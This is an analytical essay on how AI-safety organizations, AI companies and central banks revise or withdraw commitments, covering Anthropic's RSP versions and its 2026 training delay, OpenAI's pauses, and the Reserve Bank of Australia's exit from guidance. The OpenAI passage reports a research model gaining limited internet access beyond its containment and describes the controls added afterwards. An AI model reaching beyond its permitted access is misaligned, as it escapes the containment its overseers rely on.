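The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, provides the clearest case of a forecast overturning a plan. Its Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 to let AI work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. One part of the program was to build the mathematical tools. For another, ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant to an organization that would develop machine learning to use those tools.

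In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part of the program. ARIA (2025) attributed the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI, and the program's director, David Dalrymple, said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. In its revised plan, ARIA moved the £18 million from specialized systems to improving the tools so that the next generation of general AI could build on them.

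The forecast here concerned the capabilities of AI models, not the date of AGI, and it bore directly on the grant's purpose, since there is less reason to pay for a specialized system if general models will soon be able to do the same job. ARIA had also carefully said only that it intended to award the grant, and that the money would depend on finding a credible proposal with strong governance. Bidders therefore knew they might get nothing, though most would have been thinking of losing to a rival rather than of the grant being withdrawn.

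Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, changed how it makes grants. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists many experts' shorter timelines for transformative AI as the first reason for making AI grants faster. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how its staff, as their own timelines shortened, spent more of their time identifying missing projects and finding people to run them, because good applications for that work had not come in. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted, so they closed an open call for proposals, though they would have preferred to do both.

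Closing the call disappointed people who had hoped to apply, but it took no money from existing grantees. A funder that responds to a new forecast by changing how it uses uncommitted money and staff time can avoid most of the harm of breaking commitments.

### Slow plans that organizations kept

80,000 Hours kept one slow project when it shifted its focus toward AGI. In 2024 it had agreed to publish its career guide with Penguin Random House, and the book was not due out until mid-2026. It went ahead because the text was nearly finished, it had a contract, and it thought the book would reach new readers who might later work on AI. Most of the remaining delay was the publisher's, so cancelling would have saved little staff time. The new edition gained two chapters on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. The book's author, Benjamin Todd, told Qureshi in a May 2026 interview that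 not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and discussed futures ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

The Centre for Effective Altruism kept its slower plan of increasing the number of people who act on the movement's general principles, which can take years to have any effect. When 80,000 Hours announced its shift, the centre's chief of staff replied that reducing AI risk was critically important and that organizations should update on new information, but that the centre's approach would stay the same. The two decisions are compatible, because 80,000 Hours' departure from general community building left more of that work for the centre to do.

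Coefficient Giving also continued to fund work outside AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that in July 2026 the funder announced USD1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. Coefficient Giving's staff expected to give about the same amount from its main donor to AI projects that year. But many health grants do much of their good within a few years, so this is weaker evidence of patience than the other two cases.

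### How often the forecast was the main cause

The table compares the eight changes of course and the two clearest cases of a plan that survived.

| Decision | Earlier commitment | Forecast revision given as a reason? | Main reason | Who had relied on the commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI turns to safety, about 2003 | Plan to speed up AI | No | False belief that intelligence brings morality | Not clear | Two decades of work on AI risk |
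| MIRI starts new research, 2017 | Plan for mostly theoretical work | Yes | Shorter timelines, which sped up an existing trend | Staff and donors | Little progress by 2020 |
| MIRI drops that research, 2020 | Plan | No | Slow results | Staff and donors | Three years without a settled strategy |
| MIRI turns to policy, 2024 | Plan for technical research | Yes, for some staff | Pessimism about research, and a political opening | Staff and donors | Large donations in 2026 |
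| 80,000 Hours restarts headhunting, 2023 | Plan to concentrate on advising | Yes | More jobs and contacts, and shorter timelines | Hardly anyone | 24 placements by 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours shifts to AGI, 2025 | Plan to cover many causes | Yes | Shorter timelines, added to an existing priority | Student groups | Growth, then a later forecast |
| ARIA cancels a grant, 2025 | Plan, with conditions | Yes, about capabilities | Faster progress than expected | Bidders | Money moved to other tools |
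| Coefficient Giving closes an open call | Plan | Yes | Shorter timelines | Possible applicants | More active search for projects |
| 80,000 Hours keeps its book, 2025 | Contract | – | Nearly finished, and still useful | Publisher | Two new chapters on AI |
| Centre for Effective Altruism keeps its approach, 2025 | Plan | – | Belief in the movement's general principles | Community groups | More demand for its work |

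A revised forecast was the main stated reason for four of the eight changes: MIRI's in 2017, 80,000 Hours' in 2025, ARIA's, and Coefficient Giving's. In three of those, the organization already favored the new direction, and the forecast made it move faster. Only ARIA abandoned something it would probably have gone through with if AI had progressed as expected.

Even this count probably overstates the influence of forecasts, since the cases from ARIA and Coefficient Giving are well known partly because both funders wrote about faster progress. Organizations that changed course for more ordinary reasons, such as a lost grant or a departing director, are less likely to have published an essay about it. Stated reasons can also be incomplete. It is easier to tell donors that AGI is coming sooner than to tell them that the research did not work, and MIRI deserves some credit for saying that its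 research had not worked.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The outcome alone doesn't show whether these organizations were right, because a good decision can easily turn out badly when the chance of success was low. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a prospective donor asked which of its failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, named a research push that the employee dated to 2020 and 2021. The employee wrote that it had produced essentially nothing but had been "absolutely the right bet" because it was a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

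A donor can work out how much such a failure should count. Suppose that well-chosen research bets succeed 20% of the time and badly chosen ones 5% of the time, and that the donor thinks MIRI equally likely to have made either kind. After a failure, the probability that the bet was well chosen is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

The failure has lowered the donor's estimate by only four points. A success would have raised it to 80%, but the donor should expect a success only about an eighth of the time. The employee's defense is therefore reasonable, but a group that chose its projects badly could offer the same defense.

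Predictions from before the result are more informative. The employee thought MIRI's internal estimates of a project's chances were fairly accurate. There is a small record to check for its older, public research, where MIRI predicted its progress in five areas on a scale from 1 to 5 and later graded itself. For 2015 and 2016, five of its ten predictions matched the later grades exactly, and in one area it predicted 1 and gave itself 4. MIRI gave no such scores in 2017 for the private research that later failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders had thought that research was likely to succeed.

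Fundraising and audience figures have a different weakness because they measure only whether people liked the new strategy. MIRI's reserves could triple without any government coming closer to halting AI development, and 80,000 Hours might have found just as many viewers for its AI videos if it had also kept writing about pandemics.

Later forecasts are no better for judging a decision, because they can change how it looks without changing what was known when it was made. 80,000 Hours' shift in early 2025 could have looked hasty in early 2026, when the organization moved its own expectations past 2030, but farsighted by that November, when METR's assessment had led other forecasters to expect the automation of AI research in 2027.

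## Reversals by AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what many people had taken as a pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although nothing it had promised required the delay. Its leaders cited the speed of AI progress both times, in February as a reason not to restrict the company unilaterally and in November as a reason to slow down.

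### The commitment to pause, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The policy's central sentence, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements.

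According to GovAI, Anthropic could originally loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened this exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

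Anthropic also loosened some smaller requirements. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. It gave a plausible reason each time, such as that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, but each change made the policy easier to satisfy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

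The commitment affected what the company built. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic developed better classifiers, programs that screen requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It applied these safeguards as a precaution, before it was sure any model needed them. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy. Anthropic also found that it could meet ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, so ASL-3 did not test whether it would keep an expensive commitment.

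### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It now recommends, rather than commits to, the stronger security needed to stop most governments' hackers from stealing a model, and it dropped the general commitment to pause.

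Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically accelerate research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

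The second promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless, or is so secretive that nobody can assess its safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either is true. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if competitors had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy then kept the stronger requirement in place, while the new one lets Anthropic proceed.

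After readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause, the company added in April that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, goes slightly further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations it has not listed. Outsiders can tell from this that Anthropic has not ruled out a pause, but not what would lead to one.

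| Version | In effect from | Anthropic's position on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Will pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same, but may lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promises to delay in two situations only |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Remains free to pause at any time |
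| 3.4 | July 2026 | Would strongly consider pausing in other situations too |

### Whether a new forecast was among the reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these tests could not show that the risk was high either, and even a large laboratory trial left the question open. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and such uncertain results were unlikely to do that.
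- **An unfavorable political climate.** Governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Safeguards that no company can achieve alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

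This list does not include a revised date for AGI, and the timing makes that an unlikely unstated reason. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Over the next 13 months, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, which would have been a reason to keep a demanding policy for longer. Anthropic had also written the original policy expecting the technology to advance exponentially, so it could hardly claim that rapid progress was a surprise.

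The speed of progress still mattered. Laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models needing protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Ten years might have been enough time to provide it without doing either. Anthropic's decision therefore depended on its forecast, even though no change in the forecast prompted it. MIRI's decision to give up its research in 2020 depended on its forecast in much the same way.

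Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, combined two causes when he explained the change to *TIME*. He said, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "with the rapid advance of AI" it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If AI advanced just as fast but every competitor had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have no argument for going ahead without them, and its new policy would require it to delay. If AI advanced slowly and competitors did nothing about safeguards, Anthropic would still lose its place at the frontier if it paused for long, though it might have time to build the safeguards without pausing. So the main reason for dropping the commitment was what competitors were doing, and rapid progress made the problem more urgent.

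In version 3.0, Anthropic describes a careful company that pauses while others race ahead with weak protections, and says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped its commitment partly because of a forecast about its competitors' behavior. It gave no probability or date, so nobody can check this forecast the way people check forecasts of AGI.

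OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's first RSP, and GovAI counts eleven companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic counts all this as a success. But it had no assurance that others would adopt the most expensive safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet adopted either.

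### Whether Anthropic could have kept the exception instead

Version 2.2 already had an exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic could have waited and used it if needed. In a GovAI analysis that gives their personal views, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but invoked the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not honor.

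They also describe a drawback of the old policy that critics of the change tend to overlook. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive response. A rule that penalizes a company for finding danger can leave everyone less informed. The new policy removes much of this penalty and requires the regular public reports on risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must also publish the comparison and say what it has done to get governments to act.

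The comparison leaves out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have kept the old policy in force and published the new one as what it would do if it ever invoked the exception. Karnofsky considered this and thought it might not have been wrong, but decided against it. One difficulty was the new roadmap, because staff had to know whether to work toward achievable goals or toward whatever would make the risk very low. That is a good reason to give staff new goals, but a weaker reason to withdraw the old promise to outsiders. Williams and Freund themselves think Anthropic could have promised more on its own with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level.

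### Who relied on the commitment

Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the AI safety community, says that Anthropic broke a promise. He says Anthropic employees assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He also cites a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made the conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

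Mowshowitz agrees with Habryka that people relied on the commitment, and says something similar had happened before. Many people had believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and he says they made "major life decisions" based on that belief while the company did nothing to correct them. Ruben Bloom recalls that employees used this assurance in 2022 to justify working at Anthropic, and that the RSP later replaced it. Another participant in the debate wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause.

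Karnofsky rejects much of this. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his own writing on if-then commitments had recommended escape clauses. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the complaints, but is surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of those promises. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and even Habryka says that Karnofsky has been consistent.

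Karnofsky is right to ask for specifics, since nobody can judge the harm to people who relied on a promise without knowing what those people did because of it. The evidence that Anthropic gave assurances is fairly strong. It includes Habryka's conversations, Hubinger's public comments, and an admission from Thomas, who writes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He thinks this showed poor judgment, including his own, and says the policy played some role in recruiting. The evidence about how people acted on the assurances is much weaker. Nobody in these exchanges names a job that someone took or turned down because Anthropic had promised to pause.

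The people who relied most on Anthropic's commitments may be hard to find. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, suggests that the company used them to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. If that argument led a legislator not to write a bill, there would be no bill to cite as evidence. Thomas replies that the company wanted to show that such commitments worked so that governments would write them into law. Both could be true, because some legislators can treat a voluntary policy as a model for law while others use it as an excuse not to legislate.

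Habryka acknowledges that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP. That right covers some changes, since readers of any "living document" should expect better tests and clearer definitions. It less plausibly covers removing the central promise, especially when employees had been scolding people who doubted that promise. GovAI's analysis also finds that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky's consistency is a good defense of his own position, but it does not excuse the company.

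### Breaking a commitment rightly and still paying for it

Habryka also thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the policy. He thinks the old RSP was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and should never have been published. He would like the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but not because the RSP says so. He argues that a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself by accident and now wanted to hold back everyone else. He still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise.

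Mowshowitz largely agrees, and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a dangerous model to release. But he thinks the company has made later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and among AI companies and governments. He also wants its employees to stop using the word "committed" for things they only intend to do.

Karnofsky would rather people judged a revision on its merits than assumed that loosening a commitment is bad. This would make revisions easier, but it would also remove most of the pressure on Anthropic to keep its original policy. No court was going to enforce the RSP. As Mowshowitz observes, the enforcement mechanism was that people would be angry if Anthropic broke it. If outsiders forgave every well-argued revision, they would have no reason to treat a pledge differently from a plan. Criticizing even a justified reversal is therefore useful because it gives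 a company a reason to be more careful about what it promises next. But if critics punish companies more for openly reversing a commitment than for quietly reinterpreting it, companies will do the latter more often.

Anthropic lost credibility mainly with people who had taken it at its word or defended it to others, and these may be the people whose trust a safety-minded company most needs. It lost less with people who had never believed the commitment. Williams and Freund, for example, were less worried than others partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

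### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that everything is now happening faster and that the industry must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He still considers stopping AI development altogether neither possible nor desirable.

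Some reporters described the delay as a postponed release and others as postponed training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in releasing the company's latest model, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refers to training. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports a training delay, with pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, moved from November to January. The confusion probably arose because Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

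Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei described the decision as proactive, not a response to an incident.

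The RSP did not require the delay. Earlier in November Anthropic had told investors that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which might have triggered the promises in version 3.4. But one promise also depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the other on strong evidence that every competitor close to having one has contained the risk. Anthropic could hardly have had either kind of evidence while several companies were competing at the frontier and its chief executive was asking for laws to make all of them safer.

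In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 29 points a year, up from 15. At the recent rate, six weeks is worth about 3.3 points, which would have taken nearly twelve weeks at the earlier rate. This figure probably overstates what Anthropic gave up, because its staff can keep improving existing models and preparing for the postponed run.

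The delay does not flatly contradict the argument for version 3.0. Anthropic had said that a company that paused alone might fall behind and lose its influence, which is much less likely during a six-week pause than one lasting several years. The company also still does less alone than it asks of everyone. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. But Kaplan had said in February that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and by November the company evidently thought that a short stop would help.

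Faster progress was thus part of the case for fewer unilateral commitments in February and for a unilateral delay in November. A company can't justify a particular change just by saying that AI is advancing quickly. It also has to explain why faster progress favors less caution in one case and more in the other. Anthropic's best explanation is that it would have lost the lead during a long, open-ended pause but not during a short one that it controlled.

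Other pressures may have mattered as much as speed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Johnson notes that voters had just shown hostility to AI in the midterm elections and that House Democrats had promised to regulate it. Concern for its reputation may therefore have influenced the company even without a pledge to break.

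### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, and on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

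The new rules are mostly about containing models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

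In September, OpenAI paused in response to an incident, so it needed no forecast to justify the pause. It also interrupted work under way, while Anthropic postponed a training run that it had not begun. But Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident, and its delay will last at least six weeks, compared with eleven days for OpenAI's pause. A company that pauses only after incidents will have evidence that the pause was needed, but for the most dangerous failures that evidence may come too late.

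Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own policies. The new measures OpenAI describes do not support this fear, because they add controls. However, the company had earlier left the Charter's promise to assist a competitor close to AGI out of its new principles. The measures also concern the day-to-day handling of models, so they do not show whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable model for months while competitors went ahead.

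### What a pledge adds to discretion

Anthropic kept its pledge when that meant building ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and withdrew it before having to meet the much more expensive requirements above ASL-3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said in response to version 3.0 that he could recall almost no AI company that promised to do something expensive for safety later and then did it. Anthropic had not promised the November delay, so the delay is not a counterexample. It fits better with Mowshowitz's April remark that he had more hope of a company taking a particular stand now than of one keeping a promise to take it later.

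The timing allows a rough comparison with the earlier policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research was also a doubling of the pace of progress, and employees generally understood that models beyond it would need protection from state-backed hackers. If Anthropic had kept that version and judged in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, it would have had to provide the protection, pause until it could, or invoke the policy's exception. With the decision left to its discretion, the company delayed by at least six weeks. The old policy might have led to a delay of years, but Anthropic's leaders did not think a long pause was a good idea, so they would more likely have used the exception. In that case the pledge would have led to no delay, only a public admission of danger and a campaign for regulation.

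Anthropic's slowdown gives some support to Karnofsky's case for discretion. He had written that a pause by Anthropic alone might be a good idea in some future circumstances, but that he could not define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing. The company then slowed down in circumstances that its policy did not specify. But outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was long enough, because Anthropic has set no public standard for the progress it must make by January. Chris Painter of METR had raised a similar concern in February, warning that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

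People can learn what kind of company they are dealing with from a voluntary delay, and they learn more when the company loses more by delaying. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be the kind that delays whenever the danger justifies it or the kind that delays only when it would lose little. The first kind has a 60% chance of delaying in this case. If delaying means a large loss, the second kind has only a 10% chance, so an observer who sees the delay should be 86% confident that the company is the first kind. If the loss is small, the second kind might have a 50% chance, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 55%.

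It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay very damaging, though they may have been reacting to the prospect of new laws or to something else. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A six-week delay with a rising share price does not clearly meet that test, but one lasting well into 2027 while competitors released stronger models would.

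These few episodes are not enough to determine whether pledges or discretion make AI companies safer. The same companies faced different competitors, politics and models each time, and nobody knows yet whether any of the pauses prevented harm. Failures to pause are also easier for outsiders to detect when a company has made a pledge, because they can compare its actions with its promise. If a company relies on discretion, they hear about the pauses it announces, but probably not about those its managers considered and rejected.

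## How to withdraw from a commitment

An organization that has good reasons to break a commitment can still handle the withdrawal badly. AI safety organizations have published few studies of their own withdrawals, so the best evidence comes from central banks, which make public statements based on forecasts and sometimes review the results.

### Australia's "promise" not to raise interest rates

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate to 0.25%. It also set a target of about 0.25% for the yield on three-year government bonds, the annual return investors get by buying one at its current price. The bank could lower the yield by buying bonds itself. In November 2020 it cut both the rate and the target to 0.10%.

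The bank also told people when it expected to raise its main rate. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* traces how the wording changed:

| Date | What the bank said about raising its main rate |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not until employment improves and the bank is confident about inflation |
| November 2020 | Not expected for at least three years |
| February 2021 | Conditions not expected until 2024 at the earliest |
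| July 2021 | Conditions not met before 2024 in the central scenario |
| November 2021 | Possibly not until 2024, but possibly earlier |
| May 2022 | The bank raises the rate |

The bank always meant this guidance to depend on the economy. When a journalist asked in February 2021 whether such a long pledge was too good to be true, the governor, Philip Lowe, objected that he hadn't pledged anything. But people remembered the year more easily than the conditions, and many took the guidance as a promise. The bank had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but feared this would "muddy" its message of support. The bond target added to the confusion, because from October 2020 it applied to a bond that matured in April 2024.

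The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* describes how the target ended. For most of September 2021, the yield on the target bond was around 0.01%, so the bank could have dropped the target with little noticeable effect. In late October, high inflation figures pushed the yield well above the 0.10% target. The bank neither bought bonds to bring it down nor explained why, because Governor Philip Lowe wanted the board to decide at its meeting the following week. Investors concluded that the target was finished, and the yield rose from 0.24% to 0.77% between Thursday morning and Friday afternoon. The board dropped the target on November 2.

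The bank later called this exit "disorderly" and accepted that the exit had damaged its reputation. It concluded that it should have ended the target earlier, while the yield was still at or below 0.10%. It had said it would end the target before raising its main rate, but never that it might end the target before the bond matured. The board also wished it had discussed in advance what to do if the target quickly lost credibility.

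The guidance on rates did more harm to the public, because some people had relied on it when they borrowed money. Lowe apologized to them at a Senate hearing. According to the NZ Herald, he said people "did not hear the caveats" and called this "a failure on our part".

The Reserve Bank of Australia has kept reporting the damage, even though a bank that reviews itself may be lenient. In its *Framework for Additional Monetary Policy Tools at Low Interest Rates* (2026), the bank still expects the experience to weaken the credibility of any similar guidance. It had good reason to raise rates in May 2022, when inflation was above its target, but it lost credibility because of how it had made the commitment and then withdrew from it.

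The same bank had little trouble ending a separate bond purchase program, on which it had spent $281 billion, compared with about $36 billion defending the yield target. It committed to the purchases in short phases, explained before each decision what it would consider, and decided before each change took effect. The program was also easier to leave because it fixed the amount of bonds the bank would buy, not their price.

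### When to announce a withdrawal

An organization should announce its withdrawal before the commitment forces it to do anything difficult. People can then change their plans while they still have choices, and critics have less reason to suspect that the organization is withdrawing to avoid a particular burden. Anthropic, for example, announced version 3.0 of its RSP before it had a model that would have triggered the requirements it was dropping.

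Boards tend to miss this moment because a commitment is easy to leave alone while it requires no action. In July 2021, senior staff at the Reserve Bank discussed ending the target and recognised that leaving early would avoid a forced exit. The bank kept the target in case there was another wave of the pandemic, which was a reasonable precaution but left it exposed if the economy recovered quickly.

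Once outsiders can see that something is wrong, they also draw conclusions from an institution's silence. A short statement in October that the board would review the target on Tuesday would probably not have kept the yield down, but it would have given everyone the same information instead of leaving them to guess from the bank's failure to buy bonds.

Some central bankers defend withdrawing from a commitment without warning. Matthews (2015), in *3 ways the Swiss National Bank screwed up*, reports that the Swiss National Bank had promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and that an official repeated the promise two days before the bank dropped it. Jordan (2015), in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, announced the end of the policy "with immediate effect". The franc rose by 15–30%, and a few currency brokers went bankrupt.

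Thomas Jordan, the bank's chairman, later argued that the surprise had prevented an "enormous" speculative attack. A trader who knew the date in advance could have exchanged €1 million for 1.2 million francs the day before. If the euro then fell to one franc, she could have changed the francs back into €1.2 million. The bank would have borne the loss because it would have held the euros she sold.

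The Czech National Bank had a similar policy and gave more warning. It promised to keep its limit until a certain date, then signaled that it might remove the limit afterwards. Boge, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Staff's detailed assessment of additional monetary policy tools*, judge that this exit was smoother, though the bank had to absorb large speculative flows. Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided 'enormous' speculative attack, says SNB's Jordan* quotes a former Czech governor who didn't think anyone would want a surprise like the Swiss one. Jordan replied that the cases were not comparable.

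Jordan's argument works only when people can use advance notice against the organization. Fellows who learn that their funding will end in six months can only look for other jobs, which is what the funder should want them to do. The argument is stronger for some security measures. A company that plans to stop monitoring for a certain kind of misuse would help attackers by publishing the date, so it might tell regulators in confidence first. Very few research agendas, grants or testing pledges carry this risk.

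### What the announcement should contain

The organization should publish its old and new forecasts side by side so that readers can judge the size of the change. In February 2021 the Reserve Bank expected core inflation of 1.75% and unemployment of 5.25% by mid-2023. By November it expected 2.5% and 4% by the end of 2023. Some of the difference comes from the later date, but the outlook had clearly improved.

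In November the bank's central scenario still had no rate increase before 2024, but the bank dropped the target partly because an earlier increase had become more likely. If it had published only its old and new central dates, readers would have seen no change. An AI safety organization should likewise publish, along with its medians, the old and new probabilities that the event will happen while the commitment is in force.

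The organization should also announce which assumption failed, because people relying on its other commitments need to know whether those are at risk too. Suppose a funder explains that it expected research to have three years to influence AI companies and now expects only one. A grantee whose project ends in six months can tell that her grant is probably safe. If the funder says only that timelines have shortened, all its grantees have reason to start looking for other money.

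If the organization has other reasons, such as a budget shortfall or pressure from competitors, it should state them separately. Kent argues in *Additional Monetary Policy Tools* that a central bank buying bonds both to calm markets and to stimulate the economy should say so, because ambiguity makes ending the purchases harder. The Reserve Bank's framework cites the US Federal Reserve, which justified its 2020 purchases on both grounds, complicating its exit. It also cites the Bank of England, which bought bonds in 2022 purely to protect financial stability and could stop once the danger had passed.

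A funder that cancels grants because it is short of money, but blames only the revised forecast, will have trouble answering grantees who ask for their grants back when the forecast moves to a later date. Before writing the announcement, the board can check whether the forecast is the reason by asking if it would still have withdrawn with the old forecast and the present budget.

The organization should name the groups that relied on the commitment and say what each will get. Any group it has left out can then speak up before the money is spent. It should also say what will replace the commitment, since people who have lost one basis for their plans need another. In November 2021 the Reserve Bank said that rates might stay the same until 2024 or rise sooner. This was honest, but it did little to help a family choose a mortgage. A small new commitment that the organization is almost certain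 to keep would be more useful and start to repair its reputation.

### Amending, suspending or ending

An organization doesn't always have to abandon the whole commitment. The Bank of Japan widened the permitted range around its bond yield target four times before giving the policy up, and Boge and colleagues think this made its exit smoother. Similarly, a funder can stop accepting new fellows but keep paying the existing ones, so that it leaves the program without breaking its word to anyone.

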